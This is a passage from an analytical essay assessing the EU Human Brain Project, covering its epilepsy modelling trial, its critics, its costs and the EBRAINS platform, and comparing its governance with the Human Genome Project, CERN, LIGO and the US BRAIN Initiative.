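Viktor Jirsa, Huifang Wang and colleagues at Aix-Marseille University developed a model called the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help with this. The review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes how it works. Brain scans show the patient's anatomy and the connections between regions. The software represents each region by a few equations whose output can switch between normal activity and a seizure, then adjusts the equations until the simulated seizures resemble the ones the electrodes recorded. This gives an estimate of how likely each region is to start a seizure.

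The researchers first tried this on the records of 53 past patients. The model had a precision of 0.6, meaning about six in ten of the regions it picked were also on the doctors' list. This figure is hard to interpret because the doctors' list is often wrong. Where the two differed, the model may have been wrong or may have identified a region the doctors had missed.

A randomised trial can settle this because it measures whether patients get better. The trial, called EPINOV, enrolled its first patient in June 2019 and recruited 356 in all, at 11 French hospitals according to Scientific American, or 12 centres according to Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023). Doctors receive the model's report for one group of patients and plan surgery without it for the other. According to the registration reproduced in Syfrah (2018), success means freedom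 from seizures after 12 months without disabling side effects. Doctors and patients know who is in which group, which could bias judgements about side effects but is less likely to affect whether someone still has seizures.

The trial team has not yet published a comparison of the two groups. In July 2024, Pipa and colleagues wrote that they expected results within months, but in the same passage they already described the improvement in surgery as "validated through the EPINOV trial". At a public EBRAINS session on 9 December 2025, Jirsa gave "first insights" and Wang presented two patients. In one case, the model suggested that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue. That is encouraging, but two chosen cases cannot show whether the method works in general. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the evaluation phase should finish in late 2026, with the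 analysis to follow. Even if the result is good, the company turning the software into a product expects to need another clinical study before hospitals can use it.

If the trial succeeds, the Human Brain Project will deserve only part of the credit. The French National Research Agency gave EPINOV €5.3 million, less than 1 per cent of what the Human Brain Project received, and Marseille's public hospitals run the trial. The underlying method, The Virtual Brain, dates from 2008. But Jirsa told Scientific American that he could not have done the work outside EBRAINS. He was on the project's board at the time, so he had reason to credit it, but he was also well placed to know what his group had used.

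### Useful tools or a theory of the brain

The Commission asked five outside experts, led by Gordon Pipa, to assess the whole project, and published their report in September 2024. The experts thought the project had created "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and brought neuroscience significantly closer to clinical and industrial use.

The experts wrote for the body that had chosen and funded the project, and the head of the responsible department contributed a glowing foreword. They say they observed and evaluated the project over its ten years, which gave them knowledge few outsiders had and perhaps some attachment to it. None of that makes their findings wrong, and the detailed chapters are more cautious than the summary. There, the experts describe work connecting single cells to behaviour as "still in its early phase". One of the project's six showcases is a model of how ageing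 changes the brain, and the experts only hope that later research will show what it adds to the understanding of ageing.

Frégnac has a much lower opinion of the results. He praises the atlases and calls the epilepsy modelling an impressive success, but finds the results as a whole disappointing for the money spent. He writes that the technology has progressed but the main ideas in brain science are largely unchanged. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Scientific American. Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, said he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough. David Hansel, a Paris neuroscientist who never took part, complained that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer.

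Frégnac wanted a theory that connects the brain's scales, from molecules and cells through local circuits to the whole organ, and makes testable predictions. He thinks the project moved away from this goal. In its later years it relied heavily on mean field models, which treat a large group of neurons as a single average. This greatly reduces the computation needed and seems to suit epilepsy, where a seizure involves many cells at once. But neurons differ in type, connections and recent activity, and Frégnac argues that averaging discards the information these differences carry.

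He also worries about what the project called virtual experiments, in which a team fits a model to real recordings and then uses it to predict what would happen under other conditions. If another team uses that prediction to build the next model and nobody checks it on a living brain, the database slowly fills with facts about models rather than brains. Simulated data can still be very useful when its purpose is clear. In *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 30 simulated patients from the data of 30 real ones, because nobody knows for certain where a real patient's seizures start. Researchers can use the simulated patients to test methods for locating the source.

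Frégnac did not use the project's platforms and says he is not evaluating them, so his essay is weak evidence about the quality of EBRAINS. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, is a more helpful source. He told Scientific American that the project's turn towards EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool, and that similar platforms lack its scale and services. He also defended gathering data without a hypothesis when it is unclear how to reach a larger goal.

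The project's assessors and critics agree about most of the facts. Pipa and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the human brain, and Jirsa admitted that the robotics researchers still had "zero link" to the clinical group. The two sides disagree about what a project like this is for. The assessors mostly judge it by its tools, users and new collaborations, while the critics judge it by the ideas it produced.

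The project was a reasonable success by the assessors' measure. An atlas can be worth having even if it explains nothing, and the same was true of the human genome sequence. Wolf's demand for a breakthrough seems a little harsh, since nobody can plan one. Hansel's complaint is more serious because it does not depend on luck. A project with hundreds of scientists and ten years could have agreed on a few questions, even though no funder can guarantee answers.

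### How much the reforms contributed

Pipa and colleagues think the reforms helped a great deal. They say the consortium followed all of the mediators' recommendations. Scientists and engineers began to design tools together, and these joint projects produced many influential papers. The project launched six computing platforms in 2016, which Katrin Amunts described as "rather independent" at first. In the project's last three years, the platform teams adopted shared data standards and combined the platforms into EBRAINS.

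One of Frégnac's criticisms unintentionally supports part of this. He believes the turn towards brain imaging and averaged models came from the change of leadership, not from any new insight into the brain. But the epilepsy model that impresses him is built from such averaged models, so if he is right, the reforms gave more room to some of the project's best work.

However, much of what the project achieved had started before the reforms, or even before the project. BrainScaleS takes its name from an earlier European research programme. An important part of the atlas, a reconstruction of a single brain in almost cellular detail, dates from 2013. The platforms were already in Markram's plan and would have taken several years to build under any management. The upheaval also continued after 2015, with the project's senior management changing several more times between 2016 and 2020.

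The reforms most likely kept enough outside scientists willing to take part and directed the work toward things people could finish, though nobody can observe how the project would have done without the reforms. There is much less evidence that they improved the quality of the science.

### What else the money could have bought

Pipa and colleagues describe all of the project's €607 million as EU funding, while Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million. Dividing the total by 3,000 publications gives about €200,000 each. The true cost was higher because many of the researchers also had other grants, and the figure doesn't measure the papers' quality. But at that cost, the number of papers alone is a weak argument for the project.

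The Graphene Flagship, which won the same competition, appears to have achieved more. Frégnac reports that it delivered 60 to 70 per cent of the specific applications it had promised, and that its 17 spin-off companies raised more than €130 million from private investors. A study commissioned by the flagship projects that it will add €3.8 billion to the EU's economy between 2014 and 2030, though the figures for much of that period are still forecasts. Graphene is also a material with industrial uses, so its researchers had an easier task than explaining the brain. Frégnac says that no comparable economic study exists for the Human Brain Project, and doubts that its return was similar.

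A closer comparison is Germany's Bernstein network for computational neuroscience, which began in 2004. The German research ministry spent a little over €200 million on it, about a third of what the Human Brain Project received. The network built up regional centres, connected them and supported applications such as brain-machine interfaces. Frégnac calls it a success unique in European life sciences. He admires the people who ran it and does not compare results systematically, but his example at least shows that Europe had a cheaper way to organise this kind of research.

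He also describes waste. The official estimate for administration was 7 to 8 per cent of the planned €1 billion, as much as the budget for theoretical neuroscience, and each participating institution also took its own overheads. Researchers' contracts were on average shorter than under ordinary grants, even though the project was supposed to last ten years. In France, universities and the national research agency limited postdoctoral researchers to two years for fear of having to make them permanent. Teams kept losing experienced people, so they lowered their ambitions.

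The Human Brain Project may also have harmed experimental research in a less visible way, because a flagship can influence spending well beyond its own budget. Frégnac writes that some government institutions in Europe, including in France, began to suggest that laboratories already had enough data and only needed to organise it, which is cheaper than paying for new experiments and animal care. It would be hard to show how much experimental research suffered.

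Despite all this, Frégnac would like Europe to try again one day. He would choose a limited number of hard problems and give them to 10 or 20 teams, each with 5 to 20 laboratories. A separate group of theorists would work full time to fit the findings together. The same outside experts would follow the project from beginning to end, and the scientists directing it would have to be free of conflicts of interest. His model is a group of 22 laboratories that chose to work together to study how mice make a single kind of decision.

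His plan would probably have produced more neuroscience for the money, but it might not have produced EBRAINS, because individual laboratories have little reason to maintain tools for everyone else. The best use of €607 million may have been a smaller programme for the atlas, shared data and computing, with the rest going to competing research teams. Frégnac and Laurent had suggested a similar split as an option in 2014.

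### EBRAINS after 2023

If EBRAINS is the project's main legacy, the value of that legacy depends on continued funding. The project created a Belgian non-profit organisation in 2019 to run the platform. Research Professional News' *EU’s €1 billion neuroscience initiative eyes future with leadership shift* reported that the organisation later took over coordination of the whole project from EPFL.

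In March 2023, six months before the project's funding ended, the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS going. It talked to the project's managers and reopened the call in June. In January 2024 it launched a €38 million grant, which pays for further development until 2026. Spread over three years, the grant is about a fifth of the Human Brain Project's average annual funding.

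The Commission prepared another call for 2026. *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health*, a page in the Commission's research database, CORDIS, requires applicants to run the existing services, add AI tools and attract industrial users. They must also show that the services can handle large datasets reliably and go "beyond limited pilot phases or academic prototypes". The call names EBRAINS in its title, so the Commission evidently wanted the platform to survive.

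EBRAINS also plans to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a more permanent legal form for digital projects that several countries run together. A preparatory project with €1.4 million of EU money started in June 2026 and runs until November 2027, according to EBRAINS. The project is supposed to settle the governance and finances, including legally binding commitments. CORDIS gives 2029 to 2036 as the planned period of full operation. Until the consortium is in place, EBRAINS depends on fees from its eleven national branches and on winning one European grant after another.

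## How did successful collaborations steer their science?

The Human Genome Project, CERN and LIGO are often cited as successful big science, but they made decisions in quite different ways. The genome project let many laboratories compete until they had a reliable method, then moved most of the sequencing into a few large centres. At CERN, governments control the budget, while physicists propose, review and run the experiments. LIGO nearly collapsed under its early leaders and recovered under a new director, which makes it the best comparison for the Human Brain Project's crisis.

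All three also had a clearer goal than the Human Brain Project, so good governance may deserve less credit for their success than it usually gets. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the goal stayed the same and the governance differed.

### The genome project starts with competition

The idea of sequencing the human genome divided American biologists in the mid-1980s. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, said its growing momentum made him shiver. The Department of Energy, which had long studied how radiation damages genes, wanted to lead a large project. In the *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987), the department's advisers urged the country to commit to a technological project lasting many years. According to The Scientist's *NIH to Fund Genome Grants*, they wanted the department to direct the work, at a cost of about $200 million a year by 1993. The National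 Institutes of Health (NIH) preferred its usual system of peer-reviewed grants to individual scientists.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, asked a committee of biologists whether a human genome project made sense. Some of them already worked on the genome, but many knew little about the subject when they started. *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), their report, supported a special project with $200 million a year of new money. But it recommended against "one or a few large sequencing centers at present", because the technology still needed major improvement. A centre built in 1988 would probably have spent much of its money on machines that soon went out of date.

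The committee wanted individual scientists and medium-sized groups to compete for grants instead. Each group would have to aim for a five- to tenfold improvement in some part of the work, such as mapping or reading DNA. The early goal was to make maps showing where recognisable stretches of DNA lie on each chromosome. The full sequence would come later, when sequencing was cheaper.

The committee's plan centralized funding and shared services from the start but left the choice of method open. The committee wanted a central store of DNA fragments and a central database to serve everyone, and suggested choosing the groups that ran them by open competition. A majority also wanted one agency to be in charge of the money, with a board of scientists to advise it.

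Congress did not follow all of this advice and funded both agencies, starting with $17.3 million for NIH and $11.8 million for the Department of Energy, according to *Human Genome Project*, an overview of the project's history. But the report won over many biologists. Time's *The Gene Hunt* calls the report the turning point and says that Baltimore came to support the project. David Botstein, who had served on the committee, still wanted to test the project's progress and "slap it down if it becomes a monster".

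### Targets, pilots and daily data

The 1988 report became the basis for the two agencies' first joint plan, according to *The Human Genome Project after a decade* (Burris, Cook-Deegan and Alberts, 1998). By the time the Department of Energy (1990) and NIH published that plan, the technology had improved enough for them to set more specific goals for the next five years. For example, they wanted a marker about every 100,000 letters along each chromosome and a sequencing cost of no more than 50 cents a letter.

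Targets like these made failure hard to hide, because if a laboratory missed the price target, everyone would know by how much. The mapping went faster than expected, so the agencies replaced the plan in 1993, two years early, and wrote another in 1998. The Human Brain Project's targets, which were mostly counts of its output and users, were a weaker test.

Before paying for the whole sequence, NIH funded pilot projects at six American research centres in 1996 to test whether laboratories could sequence long stretches of human DNA accurately and affordably. Researchers usually cut the genome into fragments of perhaps 150,000 letters and worked out where each belonged on the map. They then broke each fragment into much smaller pieces, read these by machine and used a computer to join them where they overlapped.

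Sequencing other organisms also suggested that large centres could handle the human genome, and that the work no longer had to be spread across so many laboratories. Hundreds of scientists in many laboratories sequenced the yeast genome, which they finished in 1996. Two years later, just two centres, one in Cambridge in England and the other in St Louis, completed most of the sequence of a small worm, whose genome is about eight times as long.

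The laboratories also had to agree on what to do with their data. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, invited the leaders of the main public sequencing groups to a meeting in Bermuda. They agreed to release every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters, within 24 hours if possible, and to let anyone use it freely. These rules also helped steer the project, because funders could see how much each group was producing and groups could avoid sequencing the same regions.

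Scientists do not usually give data away so quickly. *Big data, open science and the brain* (Choudhury, Fishman and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey in which nearly half of the scientists who responded said they did not share their data, although 85 per cent of that group wanted access to other people's. One obstacle is the fear that a competitor will analyse the data first and take the credit. The genome laboratories could agree to share more easily because a stretch of sequence is a fairly standard product. But without the rules and the funders who backed them, some would surely have held their data back.

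### Large centres and the race with Celera

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a private company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years. Celera planned to skip most of the mapping, break up the whole genome at once, read the pieces and use powerful computers to put them in order. Many scientists in the public project doubted that this would work on a genome with so many repeated passages. They also worried that a company would control access to the result.

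The public project sped up. In 1999 NIH gave its main sequencing grants to three centres, at the Whitehead Institute, Washington University in St Louis and Baylor College of Medicine. Together with the Sanger Centre in Britain and the Department of Energy's institute, they produced most of the public draft. Both teams announced drafts in June 2000 and published them the following February. The public project kept filling gaps and correcting errors until April 2003, when it declared the sequence complete, about two years ahead of its original schedule. Some highly repetitive regions were not sequenced until 2022.

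The Human Genome Project did concentrate its sequencing in large centres, but about ten years after the National Research Council had advised it to wait. By then the agencies knew from the pilots and the worm genome which method worked and which centres were good at it. Celera affected the timing, and without it the concentration might have been slower or less complete. But the agencies chose the large centres for their sequencing records, which no centre had in 1988.

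The race is also evidence about governance, because two very different organisations pursued the same goal. Celera had a single management and no peer-review panels, yet it reached a draft at the same time as the public laboratories. This suggests that by the late 1990s almost any well-funded organisation with enough machines could have done the task. The comparison is imperfect because Celera also used data the public laboratories released daily, and the two sides argued for years over how much this had helped.

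Governance had a clearer effect on what happened after the sequencing. Celera charged companies for its data and restricted how others could use it. The economist Heidi Williams later compared the genes Celera had sequenced first with those already in the public project's databases. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, even though the public project caught up within a couple of years. An easier goal cannot explain this gap, since both groups of genes came from the same genome.

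The earlier decision to delay the large centres is harder to test, because we can't observe what would have happened with a single big laboratory in 1988. The committee's reasoning looks sound in hindsight, but part of the plan's success came from continued improvements in sequencing machines, which would have helped a less careful plan too.

### Who decides at CERN

CERN could not wait in the same way, because a partly built particle collider cannot run experiments. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory in 1954, and a Council of member states still makes its decisions. Each state sends two delegates, usually an official and a scientist, and has one vote. The Council approves the budget and the main programme and appoints the director general. The founding treaty also helps protect the budget from sudden changes in national politics.

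CERN's Scientific Policy Committee advises its Council on which research is worth doing. The committee's members are scientists chosen for their expertise, not to represent their countries. A separate Finance Committee of national officials reviews the finances. When CERN's managers needed a way to finish their new accelerator in 2001, they had to take detailed proposals to both committees and to a committee of the Council, according to the library record of CERN's *Funding Scenarios and Organizational Measures for LHC Completion* (2001). In 2014, the Human Brain Project had no comparable group of people who could reject its directors' plans.

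Most of the physicists who use CERN's accelerators work for universities and institutes elsewhere. They form collaborations to propose and build detectors, the large instruments that record what happens when particles collide. A committee of physicists reviews the scientific case, then the design, and CERN's management decides whether to go ahead. Three groups proposed general-purpose detectors for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring. In 1993 the reviewers let two, ATLAS and CMS, continue and turned down the third, although its leader, Samuel Ting, already had a Nobel Prize.

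An approved collaboration mostly governs itself. In ATLAS, each institute has a vote on a collaboration board, which elects a spokesperson to lead the experiment. The institutes and their national funders sign agreements on which parts they will build and pay for. The spokesperson cannot dismiss a university's physicists or take away their national grants, so the leadership has to persuade them. Decisions are slow as a result, but it is hard for a few leaders to abolish another group's part of the experiment.

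Funders check progress through review boards. The agenda for CERN's *14th Meeting of the CMS Resource Review Board RRB* (2002) included a report from the scientific reviewers, the construction budget, the detector's running costs and the agreement for sharing them. The weakness of this system is that a board can accept costs that some of its members can't yet pay. In October 2001, the agencies funding CMS accepted that its additional costs were legitimate, but many would have little or no new money before about 2004, according to CERN's *Report of budgetary decisions taken at the CMS RRB* (2001).

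### CERN's cost crisis of 2001

Those extra costs came at a bad time. In September 2001 CERN revealed that the LHC would exceed its budget by 850 million Swiss francs, or roughly $574 million. Physics World reported that the accelerator alone would now cost 3.7 billion francs, and blamed the contract for its magnets. Digging the underground cavern for CMS had also cost more than planned.

Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* reported that an external review found CERN's managers responsible. The reviewers asked for detailed spending records, clearer managerial responsibilities and a reserve for unexpected costs. It is surprising that a laboratory with almost fifty years of experience needed this advice.

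The governments were partly to blame too. Robert Aymar, who chaired the review, traced the trouble to a 9.3 per cent budget cut that came with the LHC's approval, according to Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC*. Germany had pressed hardest for savings in 1996, and CERN's staff had warned at the time that the budget was draconian, according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike*. The member states had approved a very complicated machine while cutting the money and staff to build it, and the managers had gone along. The incentives were similar in Brussels a decade later, since leaders who ask for a realistic budget risk losing their project.

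CERN acted quickly for a large organisation. In December 2001 its Council set up the external review under Aymar, who ran the international fusion project ITER. CERN's director general separately created five internal task forces to look for savings. The external committee reported to the Council, so the managers under investigation did not control it. It delivered an interim report in March 2002 and its final report in June. In CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside* (2002), Aymar described the investigation as "deep" and "open".

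CERN then paid for most of the overrun from its own regular budget. It planned to shut down two older accelerators for all of 2005, move staff to the LHC, introduce new accounting and cut research on future accelerators, according to CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002). The reviewers called the loss of other science "the price to pay" for the LHC. Alvaro De Rújula, a theorist at CERN, thought the loss might be too great and warned that turning a successful laboratory into "a mere accelerator-building company" could harm particle physics everywhere.

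De Rújula had a point, but the size of the damage is hard to know because nobody can list the experiments CERN would otherwise have done. The LHC itself survived. Aymar became director general in 2004, and the accelerator started up in 2008. Nine days later, an electrical fault damaged it and kept it out of use for more than a year. In 2012, ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists had been looking for since the 1960s.

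Member states had used an outside review to put pressure on CERN before. In the 1980s Britain pushed for one because it wanted to spend less. The reviewers told the Council to freeze permanent appointments and cut 500 of the 3,500 staff, according to Turney's *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*. But paying people to leave would have cost more in the short term, so Britain did not get the quick savings it had hoped for.

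The American Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) is the natural comparison for judging how much CERN's governance helped. It had much the same scientific aims as the LHC, including finding the Higgs boson, but Congress cancelled it, so a clear goal was not enough to save it. When the LHC's overrun came out, a German official told Physics Today, "We are not in an SSC situation." CERN's members shared a laboratory and could rearrange its budget, while the American project depended on a yearly vote in one country.

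Still, the LHC had other advantages. CERN could reuse an existing tunnel and the older accelerators that feed protons into the new one. The American project had to start from nothing in Texas, and its overrun was far larger. CERN's governance probably helped the LHC survive a moderate overrun, but it is much less certain that the LHC would have survived one as large as the American project's.

### LIGO under its early leaders

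LIGO had no established laboratory behind it and no proven instrument. Its two observatories, in Washington State and Louisiana, look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from violent events such as black hole collisions. At each site, a laser beam splits and travels along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and mirrors send the light back. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other, so the returning beams no longer match. The change in length is about a thousandth of the width of a proton.

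The theorist Kip Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, once doubted this would work. He recalls in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, III* (Thorne, 2017) that he wrote in a textbook that the method was "not promising", because it required measuring movements a trillion times smaller than the wavelength of the light. He changed his mind after long discussions with Rainer Weiss of MIT, who had worked out in 1972 which sources of noise would matter and how to deal with them. Thorne then persuaded Caltech to start its own experimental group, which hired the Scottish physicist Ronald Drever.

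Weiss, Thorne and Drever founded LIGO as a joint project in 1984. But Barry Barish, a later director, recalls in Caltech's *LIGO's Beginnings* that Weiss and Drever went on running separate projects with different approaches until Rochus Vogt, Caltech's former provost, brought them together. Vogt took charge in 1987, and under him the group made progress that the three founders had not managed on their own. It wrote a proper construction proposal in 1989, and the governing board of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that would pay for LIGO, approved the plan in 1990. By 1992 LIGO had its two sites and a formal agreement with the NSF.

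Then the project stalled. A technical review in 1992 and a management review in 1993 went very badly. Barish, a Caltech particle physicist then on an oversight committee, called them harsher than any he had ever seen (Cohen, 1998, *Barry C. Barish Oral History Interview*). He says the NSF had not released any money for construction when he took over in early 1994.

Barish thought LIGO's design was a more serious problem than the personal quarrels that people at Caltech mostly talked about, including a bitter one between Vogt and Drever. The design had not changed since 1989 and still called for an argon gas laser, although every other large gravitational-wave project had moved to more powerful and stable solid-state lasers. Postponing the switch was expensive because the mirrors' coatings suit only one colour of light, so a new laser also required new mirrors.

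The controls had a similar problem. LIGO's mirrors hang from wires so they can move freely, and small magnets correct any unwanted tilt. Each of the 15 or 20 adjustments affects several others. The group had relied on an experienced engineer who built the electronics in the style of the 1970s, with the corrections fixed in the circuits. Barish wanted computers to control as much as possible, but by then it was too late to redesign everything, and he described the result as a patchwork.

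He blamed a closed culture for much of this. When he asked for current cost information, he received the proposal from 1989. Other documents were in people's private filing cabinets. Hardly any outsiders could see what the group was doing, and there was little debate inside it.

This account comes from Barish, who replaced Vogt, and Vogt and Drever would presumably tell it differently. Barish also had a reason to stress how bad things were, since he was then trying to lower expectations about how soon LIGO would work. But the NSF's records support the outline of his account. Cook, who managed LIGO for the NSF, wrote that Caltech and MIT replaced the leadership in response to the agency's concerns about the move from development to construction.

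Vogt's years also show that a project can be in trouble even when it has one strong leader. He got LIGO approved when three equal founders could not, but he shut out the people who might have told him that the laser was out of date.

### A strict builder and an open collaboration

Barish was free because Congress had just cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, where he had helped lead one of the two large detectors. Caltech gave him a month to decide. He says he accepted because he could not prove to himself that LIGO, a project costing several hundred million dollars, was impossible.

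Barish hired Gary Sanders, his project manager from the cancelled collider, and several other people who had lost their jobs there. They revised the plan, adding staff and stronger engineering. The changes added about $100 million, bringing the total to almost $300 million, according to Barish (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II*. Outside reviewers supported the new plan, and the NSF's governing board approved it in full. The board also agreed to pay for research on a second, better set of detectors, which nobody had formally proposed.

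Sanders told a committee that he ran the construction "like a bridge building project" (*Summary Remarks*, Sanders 2001). Each manager had to deliver a specific part on a set budget and schedule. Anyone who wanted to change the design or use the reserve money had to go through a central board. By mid-2001, the team had spent $278 million of its $292 million and had almost finished.

Barish did not think research could work this way for long. In CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020), he pointed out that a physics experiment, unlike a finished bridge, usually does not do what its builders want at first, so researchers need the freedom to change their plans. He therefore wanted to mix the two styles. LIGO's design helped, because two-thirds of the construction money went into buildings and vacuum equipment that could house better detectors later.

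Barish also opened the project to outsiders. By 1996 about 200 researchers had joined an independent association of people interested in LIGO. *Defining a Research Environment* (Finn, 1996) describes the association as open to anyone. That summer the NSF asked a panel under the physicist Boyce McDaniel how outsiders should take part. The panel's *Report of the Panel on the Use of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* recommended two separate organisations. A laboratory would build and run the observatories. A collaboration, with its own rules and eventually an elected leader, would help develop the detectors and analyse the data.

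The LIGO Scientific Collaboration began in 1997. Scientists at Caltech and MIT who wanted to do research with LIGO had to join it like everyone else. Barish says convincing them took some effort, since they were giving up the advantage of having built the machine. He thought good people elsewhere would join only if they had the same opportunities. Each group also had to say what it would contribute, and every six months the collaboration compared this with what the group had done. Weiss became the first spokesperson, and a physicist from Syracuse University succeeded him.

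Anyone with something to contribute could join the LIGO collaboration, but outsiders could not see its data. The McDaniel panel wanted the data limited to members at first, and wanted the collaboration to approve all publications. These policies were almost the opposite of the Bermuda rules, with good reason, because an error in a DNA sequence is usually easy to correct, while a false report of gravitational waves could have ruined the field's reputation. The physicist Joseph Weber had announced detections around 1970 that others could not reproduce. In 2008, when the NSF's board asked about opening the data to other researchers, LIGO proposed doing so in stages.

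LIGO's first detectors made six rounds of observations over about a decade, each more sensitive than the last, and none recorded a gravitational wave. Barish had expected that they might need better detectors. The second generation, called Advanced LIGO, was meant to be at least ten times as sensitive. A detector with ten times the range covers a thousand times as much space, so it is far more likely to catch a collision. On 14 September 2015 Advanced LIGO detected two merging black holes. By 2017 the collaboration had more than 1,200 members at 108 institutions in 18 countries.

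The NSF deserves a lot of the credit for its patience with LIGO. Weiss (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, thanks the agency for taking a risk on a new field, and Barish calls its support a "miracle" because LIGO went more than 20 years with little to show. Barish thinks it helped that every NSF director during that time was a prominent scientist.

The agency's oversight had improved as well. After the bad review of 1992, it appointed a programme manager for LIGO. During construction, staff from its budget, legal and science offices met every week, and the manager visited the sites 12 to 16 times a year. A committee of outside experts, whose membership changed slowly, reviewed the project twice a year. Sanders was less impressed with how the agency handled large projects in general. He said it had no standard way to decide whether a project was ready for construction,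 and tended to review, fail and reorganise projects until something worked.

### LIGO's repair and the Human Brain Project's

The Human Brain Project and LIGO both removed the people in charge, brought in outside advice and gave a wider group of scientists a say. But the Human Brain Project spread authority over larger boards, while LIGO put one experienced manager in charge of construction. He had more authority over the old team than a committee of its members would have accepted. Outside scientists influenced LIGO's research through a separate collaboration, which let them shape the science without repeatedly changing the building's design.

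The Human Brain Project might have benefited from a similar split. Its platforms needed engineers, deadlines and a single person responsible for each product, while the brain research needed competing ideas. After 2015 one board still led both. But the split at LIGO worked partly because everyone needed the same two observatories. Sanders (2001) argued in *Managing LIGO* that the technology largely determines how a collaboration should be organised. Brain research is closer to the case where the instruments are spread over many sites. In that case, Sanders expected the work and the responsibility to be spread out too, with a central organisation to coordinate them.

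LIGO's repair was also harder on people. Barish says his first task was to make the project smaller by moving out those who could not contribute constructively. *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview* (Cohen, 1998) reports that many of the original scientists left. Vogt stayed for two or three years in roles that never suited him. Barish later thought he should have removed Vogt completely at the start, and that his biggest mistake was keeping some other unhappy people for too long. The Human Brain Project, by contrast, kept most of its partners and added new ones. That was fairer to the scientists but made it harder to stop work that was going badly.

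The timing of the two crises mattered too. The NSF withheld the construction money until LIGO had a credible plan, so the worst years delayed the project but used relatively little money. The European Commission was already paying the whole consortium when the open letter appeared. Stopping then would have put many researchers out of work, and the Commission had already publicly committed itself to the project.

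LIGO is the best evidence of the three that governance can matter independently of the goal. The project made little progress for several years under one form of management, then moved quickly under another. Physicists wanted to detect the same waves before and after the change in 1994, and the two sites were already settled. Even the idea of starting with a simple detector and replacing it later was in the proposal that the NSF's board approved in 1990, according to LIGO's own chronology.

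The comparison is imperfect. Barish had more money than Vogt, and he could hire skilled people who were looking for work because Congress had cancelled the collider. Solid-state lasers were also improving. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied LIGO for many years, was unsure at the time whether its science was ready for such routine management, and he left the question open in the abstract of *Growing Pains*. The detection in 2015 suggests that the change did no lasting harm, but it came 21 years later, after many other decisions.

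The clear goal probably also helped Barish's team repair the project. When they argued about lasers, they could ask which one would make the detector more sensitive, and a measurement would eventually settle the question. The people who reorganised the Human Brain Project had no such test and had to negotiate, so it is not surprising that most of the existing subprojects survived.

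## What do brain research programmes organised differently show?

CERN and LIGO differ from the Human Brain Project in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Other programmes are more similar to it. The US BRAIN Initiative began in the same field and year, and met similar doubts. Some of the Human Brain Project's leading critics helped found the International Brain Laboratory (IBL), which studies how mice make decisions. The Graphene Flagship studies a material, but it won the same European competition as the Human Brain Project, with the same budget and start date.

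None of these programmes had a comparable revolt, which makes the Human Brain Project's management look worse, although each of the others also had an easier goal or easier funding. The Human Brain Project compares better on scientific results. The American programme and the IBL have produced impressive data and tools, but neither has produced the sort of general theory that Frégnac wanted, so better management alone would probably not have given Europe one.

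### The BRAIN Initiative asks the field first

When President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, he proposed spending about $110 million in its first year. Many American neuroscientists found its goals vague and feared it would take money from other brain research. According to Scientific American, officials responded by putting the initiative on hold. They named a panel of 15 leading brain researchers, who spent a year defining the programme with help from public workshops.

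The panel set seven priorities rather than choosing a single theory or method. The priorities included identifying the brain's cell types, mapping its circuits, recording its activity and testing which activity causes behaviour. The first five years would go mainly to developing tools, and the next five to using them.

Like Markram's plan, this one put building tools before answering scientific questions. The neuroscientist Donald Stein called it a mistake to pay for new technology before deciding exactly what to measure. But brain researchers had chosen which tools they wanted, and many groups competed to build them. NIH also required applicants to its computational tools programme to have future users evaluate the tools. The Human Brain Project's managers decided to put users first only after the project's crisis.

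Extra money also helped to calm American scientists. Congress gave the initiative its own appropriation, which it later cut. NIH's other spending on similar research kept growing by an average of 4.2 per cent a year, according to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025). American scientists who had feared for their grants therefore had less to complain about than Europeans, whose national funders were supposed to pay for about half of the Human Brain Project. It is hard to say how much of the calm came from the workshops and how much from the extra money.

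### Ten years of competing teams

Bader and colleagues work for NIH and are assessing their own programmes. NIH spent roughly $1 billion over ten years on research into brain circuits, the networks of neurons that work together. Researchers proposed their own topics, and a team could apply for a pilot grant and then compete for a larger, five-year one. Of the 17 team projects that began in 2014 and 2015, 59 per cent won a larger grant, so a pilot did not guarantee one. More than half of the 20 larger team grants went to projects from outside this group.

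Bader and colleagues call this arrangement highly successful. The success rate is hard to interpret, because it could reflect either good pilots or reviewers' reluctance to reject applications. Of the original team projects, 76 per cent later received an NIH grant of some kind, which is close to the renewal rate of comparable NIH centres. About two in five teams did not get the larger grant, yet no revolt followed. Scientists are probably more willing to accept losing an open competition than losing their place because three directors changed the plan.

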